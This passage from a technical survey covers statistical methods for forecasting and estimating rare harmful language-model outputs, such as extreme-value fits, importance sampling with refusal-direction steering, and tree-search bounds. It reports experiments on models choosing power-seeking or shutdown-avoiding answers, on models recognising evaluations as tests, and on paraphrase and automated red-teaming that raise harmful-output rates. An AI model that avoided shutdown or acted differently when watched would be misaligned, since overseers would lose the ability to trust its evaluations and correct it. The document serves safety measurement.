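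Changes in traffic are easier to handle if the auditor can describe them. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (Shin, Lee and Kang, 2025) extends conformal survival limits to populations whose mix of subjects differs from that of the calibration data. An auditor could apply the same idea to prompts by giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common, but this can't help with kinds of prompt missing from the calibration set.

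Recalibrating continuously avoids the need to describe the change. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) do this in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* for AI agents that work through a stream of tasks. They predict an upper limit on the number of steps before an agent succeeds, then make later limits more cautious when one fails and less cautious when one holds. They run only some tasks far enough to check the limit, and use the same kind of weighting to account for the rest. Their guarantee is for average coverage over the whole stream, so 90% coverage over a year of steady traffic still allows a month in which every limit fails. For unsafe outputs, a service would need a lower limit instead.

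## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from a small evaluation

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know how risky the worst of the next million will be. A waiting-time limit that may fail for a tenth of all prompts is no help here, because that tenth may include the riskiest ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, measured the query risk of each prompt in a small test set. They found that the highest risks grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, and extrapolated this trend to far larger numbers of prompts.

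### Three measures of risk across many queries

Suppose a service receives n queries (prompts) with query risks p_1, …, p_n. Jones and colleagues summarise these risks in three ways:

- The *worst-query risk* is the largest of the n risks.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose risk exceeds a threshold.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful output when the service answers each query once, 1 − (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_n).

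The three can differ widely, as two services with 100,000 queries each show.

| Measure | Every query has a risk of 10^-5 | One query has a risk of 50%, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 50% |
| Behaviour frequency above 10% | 0 | 0.001% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 50% |

The worst-query risk matters most when someone can find a query that elicits harmful output and reuse it. For independently drawn queries, the expected aggregate risk depends only on the average query risk, but a small test set may miss the few queries that account for most of that average.

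### Fitting a line to the ten highest scores

Let Q(n) be the risk level that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use Q(n) to forecast the highest risk among n queries. They estimate Q(n) from m test queries in four steps.

1. Convert each query risk p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A risk of 0.1% becomes −1.93, a risk of 1% becomes −1.53 and a risk of 50% becomes 0.37.
2. Rank the scores and estimate the *survival probability* S of each, which is the share of all queries that score higher. For the i-th highest score, the estimate is i/(m + 1).
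3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
4. Find the score at which the line reaches ln(1/n), and convert it back into a risk, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Jones and colleagues don't state the formula in the second step. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) inferred it from one of Jones and colleagues' graphs.

Suppose an auditor tests 999 queries. The riskiest has a query risk of 1% and a survival probability of 1/1,000, and the tenth riskiest has a query risk of 0.1% and a survival probability of 1/100. The eight between them lie on the line through these two points. On this line, the score rises by 0.405 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries. Each such rise multiplies −ln p by two thirds, which gives the following forecasts.

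| Number of queries | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1 million | 26% |
| 10 million | 40% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. One query in about 51,000 has a risk above 10%, and one in 47 million has a risk above 50%. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues draw n query risks at random, using the measured risks for the bulk of the distribution and the line for the tail, and combine them with the formula above.

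With only ten points, the forecast depends heavily on luck. If the riskiest test query had a risk of 2% instead of 1% and the other nine stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 13% to 25%.

Q(n) is also a typical value for the worst of n queries, not a safe upper limit. Each query has a 1/n chance of reaching it, so the worst of n queries reaches it 63% of the time. The worst of 100,000 queries has a 95% chance of staying below Q at about two million queries, which is 30% in the example.

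### Why the tail might be straight

The line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws. By its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the distribution of the maximum of n independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, can converge to only three types as n grows. Heavy tails such as power laws lead to the Fréchet type, and many distributions with an upper bound lead to the Weibull type. The Gumbel type covers many distributions in between, including the exponential and the normal.

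For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, the chance of exceeding x is

S(x) = 1 − exp( −e^(−(x − μ)/β) ).

When x is large, the inner exponential is small. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε, ln S(x) is close to −(x − μ)/β, which is a straight line in x.

Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel type with an analogy. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average loss (the average of −ln p) falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Searching more queries for the riskiest one resembles extra training, so −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest query may rise linearly with ln n. The analogy makes this linear relationship plausible but doesn't prove it.

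Even a tail of the Gumbel type can curve on a plot of score against log probability. If scores follow a normal distribution, a straight line through the scores exceeded by one query in 100 and one in 1,000 gives a one-in-a-million level of 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the true level is 4.8. The forecast therefore overestimates the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. Tails heavier than exponential lead to underestimates.

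Ten scores are too few to determine which kind of tail a model has. The shape parameter ξ is 0 for the Gumbel type, positive for heavy tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. When the true value is 0, an estimate of ξ from ten scores has a standard error of about 0.32, according to the standard large-sample formula. In the worked example, if the level and slope at the tenth-highest score stay the same, changing ξ to −0.3 lowers the forecast for a million queries from 26% to 1.9%, and changing it to 0.3 raises the forecast to 99.9%.

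Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that small samples can give misleading estimates of the tail-shape parameter ξ. In a pilot that scored the toxicity of text from one language model, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. That estimate used the 100 highest scores in each condition, and the fit passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 15 times as many prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold in each condition. The estimate also depends on the scale of the scores, since toxicity scores between 0 and 1 produced an apparent heavy tail that disappeared after a transformation removed the upper limit.

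### Forecasting requests for dangerous information

The main experiments cover 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. For each, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries that might draw out harmful instructions. They removed queries that already contained the key piece of information, then measured query risks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

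Estimating these risks by sampling would have taken an enormous number of outputs, so most of the experiments used proxies that need less compute. One is the probability that the model outputs a particular harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass but excludes every other wording of the same information. Another is the probability of the key word alone, given the query and the start of that sentence. This probability is larger, but it represents an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply. The third proxy is the share of sampled outputs that contain the key word anywhere. It is closest to the real risk but takes by far the most compute.

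They repeatedly split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normal. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
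|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all settings | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, 100 test queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Extra test queries improved the line's forecasts far more than the baseline's, and the line's advantage was largest for behaviour frequency. For the aggregate-risk tests, Jones and colleagues simulated up to 500,000 queries by sampling with replacement from the 100,000. The aggregate risk was sometimes high even though no single query was very risky.

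Forecasts of the worst-query risk fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

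For a developer deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method should underestimate half the time, but a forecast that gave Q(n) exactly would do so 63% of the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk.

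Schwarzer and Niekum trace this tendency to the second step of the method. With 1,000 test queries, the method assigns the highest score a survival probability of 1 in 1,001, meaning that one query in 1,001 would exceed it. The true probability varies between test sets and averages about 1 in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The method therefore treats the highest scores as less rare than they usually are and overestimates how much scores will grow beyond them. A different formula for the survival probabilities can remove this bias, but not the accompanying random error.

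### Sampled outputs, power-seeking and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues repeated the test with sampled outputs on a smaller scale. They drew 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using topics on which none of the first 100 queries had a risk above 50%. The forecasts' average error for the worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for reusing the highest risk in the test set. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which the worst-query risk rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in deployment.

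These errors are small partly because the risks are larger, which leaves less room for a mistake of several powers of ten. Sampling also exaggerates the highest risks. If 10,000 queries each had a true risk of 1% and were each sampled 100 times, the highest share of harmful outputs for any query would probably be 6% or 7%. Comparing forecasts with deployment risks measured the same way can't reveal this error. Jones and colleagues suggest spending fewer samples on queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, or using importance sampling to estimate each query's risk with less computation.

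Another experiment covered ordinary uses of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business gives an assistant for work such as sales or medicine. The same model then answered two-option questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of such an answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the error was 14 points for the forecast and 18 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined answers to ten questions. The researchers note that choices on synthetic questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

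They also used the forecasts to plan *automated red-teaming*, in which one model writes queries meant to make another misbehave. With a fixed budget, a tester could generate many queries with Claude 3.5 Haiku or 10 to 100 times fewer with the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing by forecast gave the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. A wrong forecast wastes only some computing time, so this use needs much less accuracy than a release decision.

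### Why the forecast is not a bound

An upper confidence limit from a clean test holds whatever the tail probability is, but the forecast has no such guarantee because it depends on the tail staying straight beyond the test data.

Suppose that the scores of service A's queries follow a straight line exactly and the riskiest query in a million has a risk of about 10^-4. Service B receives the same mixture, except that one query in 100,000 is of another kind, with a risk of 10%. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none of that kind, in which case both services get the same forecast. Over a million queries, however, B receives about ten of the dangerous kind, so its worst-query risk is 10%, a thousand times the forecast. Those queries alone give it a 63% chance of at least one harmful output. Even a test set of 10,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and finding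 inputs much rarer than these requires methods other than random sampling.

A small test set implies very little about the worst query unless the auditor makes an assumption about the tail of the risk distribution. After 1,000 test queries, an auditor can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of queries are riskier than the riskiest one tested. Among a million queries, that allows about 3,000 riskier ones, with no limit on how risky they are.

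Statisticians have tried to replace the fitted line with a worst case. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) calls the assumptions behind extrapolation "rather difficult (or impossible) to verify" and looks for the worst distribution within some distance of a baseline model, but the analyst still has to choose that distance. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) considers every tail whose density curve is convex, meaning that it falls more and more gently. That condition excludes service B, whose density rises again at a risk of 10%, so the worst case would still be too optimistic for B.

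Schwarzer and Niekum found something similar with real prompts when they applied the forecast to those marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They defined the risk of a prompt as the probability that the reply starts with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

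Jones and colleagues may have seen far fewer underestimates because they generated all the queries for a topic from one set of instructions, which makes an isolated group like service B's less likely than in real traffic. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, likewise say that the regular growth of the highest risks may reflect the mixture of prompts in a data set more than the distribution of a model's outputs. A line that fits one collection of queries may therefore fail on another, even for the same model.

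Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast's error, and train the model to reduce it without raising any input's risk. In two artificial settings, the squared error fell by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible typically cut the squared error by a factor of about three. Only those who can retrain the model can use the method, and it is not guaranteed to straighten the tail for kinds of input missing from the training pool.

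### When deployment queries differ from test queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. If the riskiest kinds of query in the worked example become ten times as common after release, the worst of 100,000 queries will be about as risky as the worst of a million was before, at 26% instead of 13%. New kinds of query can change the highest risk by any amount. As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues suggest measuring the highest query risk during deployment and refitting the line as new queries arrive.

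Users who adapt are harder to account for. The attackers in the experiments write queries without learning from the replies, but a real attacker who finds a query with a 13% risk can send it 50 times and succeed at least once with probability 99.9%. An attacker who improves each query in response to the last reply isn't drawing from a fixed distribution.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In an experiment in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

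Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoid much of this mismatch by testing on real users' conversations. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to the new model's conversations with users and compare the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

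Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. Williams and colleagues finalized the GPT-5.4 predictions after the model's release but before looking at the results.

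The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in the forecast of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated software and the live service. Changes in what users asked mattered less, and with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That result covers successive models with similar uses, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to a model with substantially new abilities.

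Outside auditors rarely have access to such traffic. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates with this error are accurate enough to roughly rank common failures. OpenAI's system card for a later model, *GPT-5.5*, also estimates rates of disallowed content on conversations resembling real traffic.

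These tests support using past traffic to predict failures that are common enough to count, but they don't test extrapolation to rarer ones. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Angell and colleagues did forecast the risk of the worst unseen query, and they report reliable results from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries. But the remaining 70% is only 2.3 times as many queries, whereas going from a test of 1,000 queries to a day with a billion requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of the worst-query risk only up to a factor of 900.

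## Estimating one prompt's risk with access to the model's probabilities

Forecasts for a large number of prompts start from the query risk of each test prompt, which is slow to measure by counting harmful outputs. To estimate a query risk of 10^-6 with a relative standard error of 10%, an auditor needs about 100 harmful outputs, which takes about 100 million samples.

An auditor who can run the model and read its token probabilities can sample from a less safe version of the model and correct for the difference, as Angell and colleagues do. The auditor can also search for harmful replies and add up the replies' exact probabilities, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* proposes. Both methods can detect risks far too small to find by counting harmful replies in ordinary samples, but neither can show that a risk is that small.

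### Importance sampling

Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives reply y to a fixed prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The query risk is

p = Σ P(y) h(y),

summed over all possible replies. *Importance sampling* draws replies from a different distribution Q, the *proposal distribution*, which produces harmful replies more often. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) gives

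p = Σ Q(y) × w(y) × h(y), where w(y) = P(y) / Q(y).

The right-hand side is the mean of w(y)h(y) over replies drawn from Q. The auditor therefore draws n replies from Q, adds up the weights w of the harmful ones and divides by n. If Q can produce every harmful reply that the model can, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions equals p.

Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer, and gives the harmful one with probability 10^-4. The proposal gives it half the time, so each harmful answer has a weight of 10^-4 / 0.5, or 2 × 10^-4. About 250 of 500 draws from the proposal will be harmful, which gives an estimate of about 250 × 2 × 10^-4 / 500 = 10^-4, the correct risk. The standard error is 4.5% of that value. Plain sampling would need about five million outputs to be as precise, and 500 plain samples would have a 95%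 chance of containing no harmful answer.

With only one harmful answer, the auditor could simply read its probability off the model. Real prompts have a vast number of harmful replies, each with its own weight, and the estimate is precise only if those weights are similar. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. The variance of the estimate, divided by p², is

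(1/n) × ( (1 − r)/r + D/r ),

where r is the share of the proposal's replies that are harmful. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how much the proposal's mix of harmful replies differs from the model's own mix. In the example r is 0.5 and D is 0, because there is only one harmful reply to get right.

The ideal proposal would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But building this proposal requires already knowing p.

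### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Angell and colleagues approximate the ideal proposal with *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs and needs no training. They compare the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove that direction from the activations. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies, but also more replies that the original model would hardly ever write, so both r and D rise.

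A weight is a density ratio, so small differences between the models' token probabilities multiply over a long reply. Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the weights under control:

- *Mixing* averages the steered model's probabilities for each token with the original model's. If the original model has a share α in this average, no token can have a weight above 1/α.
- *Switching* lets the steered model write only the first few tokens, after which the original model finishes the reply. The later tokens have the same probability under P and Q, so they don't affect the weight.

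With α = 0.5 and a switch after five tokens, no reply can have a weight above 2^5, or 32. With mixing alone, the limit for a 200-token reply would be 2^200. Switching suits refusals because the opening words often determine whether the model complies.

Angell and colleagues choose the steering strength, the share α and the switching point by adapting the *cross-entropy method*. They generate replies with randomly chosen settings, weight the harmful ones to match the original model's probabilities, and select the settings that give these replies the highest weighted average log-probability. They can score every candidate on the same replies, without new samples. They chose the settings on a tenth of the queries and used them for the rest. For every model they tested, the chosen settings gave a lower error than the other steering strengths they tried.

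### How large the saving is

The test used the same 313 harmful requests and five models as the comparison of greedy decoding with repeated sampling. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 proposal samples generally agreed with counts from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues therefore report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but each proposal sample takes more computing time because both models have to process it.

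They found similar savings for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (made-up facts), using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behavior.

The reference counts are themselves uncertain. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for a measured risk of 10^-3, but the printed upper end, 1.8 × 10^-4, is below the lower end. The correct interval for 10 harmful outputs in 10,000 is 4.8 × 10^-4 to 1.8 × 10^-3. For one harmful output in 10,000, it is 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4, a range of more than two orders of magnitude.

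The comparison also left out every query with no harmful output in 10,000 samples. A query with a true risk of 10^-5 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful output in that many samples. If it does, its measured risk is at least 10^-4, which is ten times too high. The test therefore supports the method for risks down to about 10^-4 but provides little evidence about smaller ones.

### Rewording a query

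With estimates that needed less computation, Angell and colleagues could measure how much a request's wording affects its estimated risk. They had Grok-3, a language model from xAI, write 25 versions of each of 309 requests. It refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not designed as attacks, but they often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5.0 × 10^-12 in the original wording to 1.5 × 10^-3 in the riskiest rewording. For another request, to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 1.3 × 10^-7 to 0.28.

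The highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the riskiest rewordings with plain sampling. They drew 100 outputs per query for 100 requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the riskiest one for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a prompt's low query risk also applies to its paraphrases.

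They then used the estimates to forecast risks on unseen queries. If a share F of the test queries have a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F^n.

With about 2,300 test queries and 5,400 new ones, one test query above τ gives a forecast of 90%. If none is above τ, the forecast is 0, even though, at 95% confidence, up to 0.13% of such queries could be above it. Unlike a fitted extreme-value line, this formula can't predict risks higher than any in the test set.

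Angell and colleagues tested these forecasts by splitting the 7,725 rewordings at random. Each of the 309 original requests very probably had at least one version in the test set. This made the test easy, because the "unseen" queries were mostly new wordings of requests already used in the forecast.

### Why an unbiased estimate is usually too low

An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but the average may depend on rare, very large overestimates. In that case most auditors will get an estimate that is too low.

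Suppose a model's query risk of 10^-4 comes from two kinds of harmful reply. The model complies openly with probability 2 × 10^-5, and it begins with a refusal but then gives the information anyway with probability 8 × 10^-5. Steering makes the model comply openly half the time, but produces the second kind of reply only once in 100,000 replies. Replies of the first kind therefore have a weight of 4 × 10^-5, and those of the second kind have a weight of 8.

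If many auditors each draw 1,000 replies from the proposal, 99% of them will see none of the second kind and will estimate the risk at about 2 × 10^-5, a fifth of its true value. The other 1% will see one and get an estimate of about 8 × 10^-3, 80 times the true value. The estimates average to the true risk of 10^-4, as they should in theory.

The 99% can't detect the problem from their data. All their harmful replies have the same weight, so the standard error they calculate is only 3% of their estimate, while the true standard error is eight times the query risk. Mixing and switching don't solve the problem either, because a weight of 8 is well below the limit of 32.

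Auditors often check importance sampling with the *effective sample size*, which is highest when all the observed weights are equal. In this example, it would be at its maximum among the harmful replies. Yang and colleagues warn that unseen kinds of event can make D arbitrarily large while the effective sample size stays high. The search for a good proposal has the same limitation, because its settings can't reflect a kind of harm that never appears among the trial replies.

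### What an estimate of 10^-12 means

The estimate of 5.0 × 10^-12 for Phi-4 would mean one harmful reply in 200 billion. If a service answered this prompt a billion times a day, a harmful reply would occur once every 200 days on average. That is too rare to confirm by counting, and the estimate may have missed more likely kinds of harm. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly 0, which means only that the judge flagged none of the sampled replies.

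Markov's inequality gives a lower confidence limit on the risk, p, however poor the proposal. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and has mean p, so it is at least 20p no more than 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower confidence limit, which for Phi-4 is 2.5 × 10^-13. There is no corresponding upper limit, because an estimate can be far below p most of the time. The lower limit applies to the probability that the judge flags an output, including false alarms.

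Testing a method at such low probabilities requires events whose true probability is known from another source. Yang and colleagues use the event that a particular token v appears somewhere in the output. The chance that v first appears at a given step is the average, over ordinary outputs, of the model's probability for v at that step, counted as zero if v has already appeared. Adding these averages over all steps gives the probability of the event. Outputs contribute to the estimate even if they don't contain v, so it can be accurate to within about 1% for probabilities near 10^-9.

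A new way of building proposals changes the model's weights instead of its activations. Training makes the event more common, while a KL penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model. The method was tested on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. For single-token events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, after accounting for training.

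The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, for events with probabilities below 10^-7. The target token also specifies exactly what training should make more common. Harm that a judge can recognise only in a finished reply provides much less guidance, and nobody has a reference value for the probability of such harm at 10^-9.

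### Two other ways to estimate rare outputs

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare outputs by repeatedly editing a text. A program cuts the current text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favours extreme scores. It repeats this while varying how strongly the rule favours them, then combines the results and corrects for the rule's bias to recover the original probabilities.

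They tried it on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, with a single prompt and completions of 100 tokens. One score measured how hard the text was to read, and the other was the log-probability of the completion. For each score, the method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did with the same number of tokens, about 400 million. Some of the least readable texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model assigned them a fairly high probability.

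Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates in the tails by almost 100%, so Dorman and colleagues think those estimates are probably accurate only to the order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event, because a yes-or-no verdict on harm can't guide the search until it has found a harmful text. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to their own events, it found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10^-5.

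In a May 2026 post, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a safe model complies with a harmful request by blending it with an unsafe one. They average the two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities, with weight α on the safe model and 1 − α on the unsafe one. They measure how often the blends comply at different values of α, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate using only rates below 50%, and extend the line to α = 1, which is the safe model alone.

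The line is easiest to justify if compliance depends on a single choice between two tokens. Suppose the unsafe model complies 95% of the time and the safe one once in 100,000 times. The blended model then complies 20% of the time at α = 0.3 and 1.4% at α = 0.5. A straight line through the logarithms of those two rates predicts a rate of 1.7 × 10^-5 at α = 1, where the true rate is 10^-5. For whole replies, the straight line is only an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold in other settings.

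They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The task was to identify which of the requests that produced no compliance in 100 samples would produce some in 100,000. The method ranked these requests as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many samples. But a good ranking doesn't require accurate probabilities, so this result doesn't show how close the estimates were. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version tested sampled directly from the unsafe model, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

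### Adding up harmful replies in a tree

An auditor can compute a lower bound with no sampling error by adding up the exact probabilities of harmful replies. The possible replies to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the model's token probabilities give the exact probability of reaching any point. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a program that explores part of this tree and stops following a branch once the judge classifies the text so far as harmful.

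The method assumes that a reply which has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. Let s_1, …, s_k be the harmful beginnings that the program finds. None of them continues another, because the program stops at each one, so no reply can start with two of them. The probability that a reply starts with one of them is therefore the sum of their probabilities. By assumption, the judge would call every such reply harmful, so

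P(s_1) + … + P(s_k) ≤ p.

The proof doesn't depend on how the program chooses branches, so a bad choice only makes the bound smaller. The program favours text that is likely and that produces internal activations similar to those of harmful replies.

The assumption about the judge holds for one that looks for forbidden words, because later text can't remove them. It may fail for a judge that reads the whole reply and decides that a later correction makes it harmless. In that case, the auditor can instead count only complete replies, which gives a valid lower bound for any fixed judge. The bound also applies only to the sampling settings used in the search. Sampling from only the ten most likely tokens gives each of them a higher probability than sampling from the full vocabulary, so a bound computed for the first setting may be too high for the second.

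The paper reports seven tests, and most of them used a list of forbidden words as the judge. Each method could use only about 1,000 tokens. The results below are for sampling from the ten most likely tokens at temperature 1.0.

| Model and subject of the request | Harmful share of plain samples | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 0 | 0 to 0.264 | 2.3 × 10^-14 |
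| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 0 | 0 to 0.052 | 4.3 × 10^-7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hacking | 0 | 0 to 0.092 | 7.9 × 10^-10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, robbery | 0 | 0 to 0.102 | 1.8 × 10^-8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explosives | 0 | 0 to 0.064 | 1.3 × 10^-17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, robbery | 8.6% | 0.024 to 0.207 | 4.2 × 10^-9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hacking | 4.7% | 0.006 to 0.161 | 5.2 × 10^-16 |

In the first five tests, the tree search proved that harmful replies were possible when plain sampling had found none. In the last two, harmful replies were common enough to appear in a few dozen plain samples, and sampling gave lower bounds on their probability that were millions or trillions of times higher than those from the tree search.

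The lower bound depends partly on how well the search went, so a tiny bound isn't evidence that the risk is tiny. For Llama-3.1-8B and explosives, letting the model choose among 20 tokens instead of ten raised the bound from 1.3 × 10^-17 to 2.2 × 10^-7.

The upper limits from plain sampling are high because the token budget was small. A thousand tokens is enough for only about 12 replies from Phi-4, and if all 12 are harmless, the two-sided interval still extends to 26.4%. A million tokens would be enough for about 12,000 replies, and if all of them were harmless, the limit would fall to 0.03%.

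### Why showing safety takes more than showing risk

The tree can also provide an upper bound. The query risk is at most 1 minus the total probability of the complete replies in the tree that the judge has labeled harmless. For a bound of 10^-4, those replies must have a total probability of at least 99.99%.

This is impractical even for a very predictable model. Suppose a reply has 128 tokens, and the model chooses each from two options with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The most likely reply has a probability of only 28%, so finding it harmless still leaves an upper bound of 72% on the risk. Covering 99.99% of the total probability means checking about 80 billion replies, including most of those that use the less likely option seven times. With plain sampling, about 30,000 harmless replies give a 95% upper confidence limit of 10^-4.

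The tree is much better at showing risk than at ruling it out, because every reply that continues a harmful beginning counts as harmful, whereas a reply that begins harmlessly may still turn harmful.

Importance sampling has the same limitation. An auditor may want an upper limit u that holds whichever replies the judge labels harmful. The harmful replies could be the ones with the highest weights P/Q, with a total probability of u under the model. The proposal produces these replies no more often than the model does, because the average of P/Q over the proposal's replies is 1 and these replies have the highest values. So n draws from the proposal miss all of them with probability at least (1 − u)^n, and the auditor needs at least about 3/u draws for 95% confidence, as many as with plain sampling.

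A proposal can do better only if the auditor has grounds to assume that it makes every important kind of harmful reply more common. Without that assumption, the auditor knows only that Llama-3.2-3B's risk on the explosives prompt is at least 4.3 × 10^-7 and, at the sampling interval's confidence level, at most 0.052. The upper bound comes entirely from about 69 plain samples, and more tree search would not lower it in practice.

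## Rare inputs that trigger a bad output

With greedy decoding, a model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so every prompt has a query risk of either 0 or 1. The only randomness is in which input the model receives. If one input in a billion triggers a bad output, an auditor who tries a million random inputs will almost certainly see none. The auditor can then conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of a bad output is below 3 × 10^-6, but cannot distinguish 10^-9 from 0.

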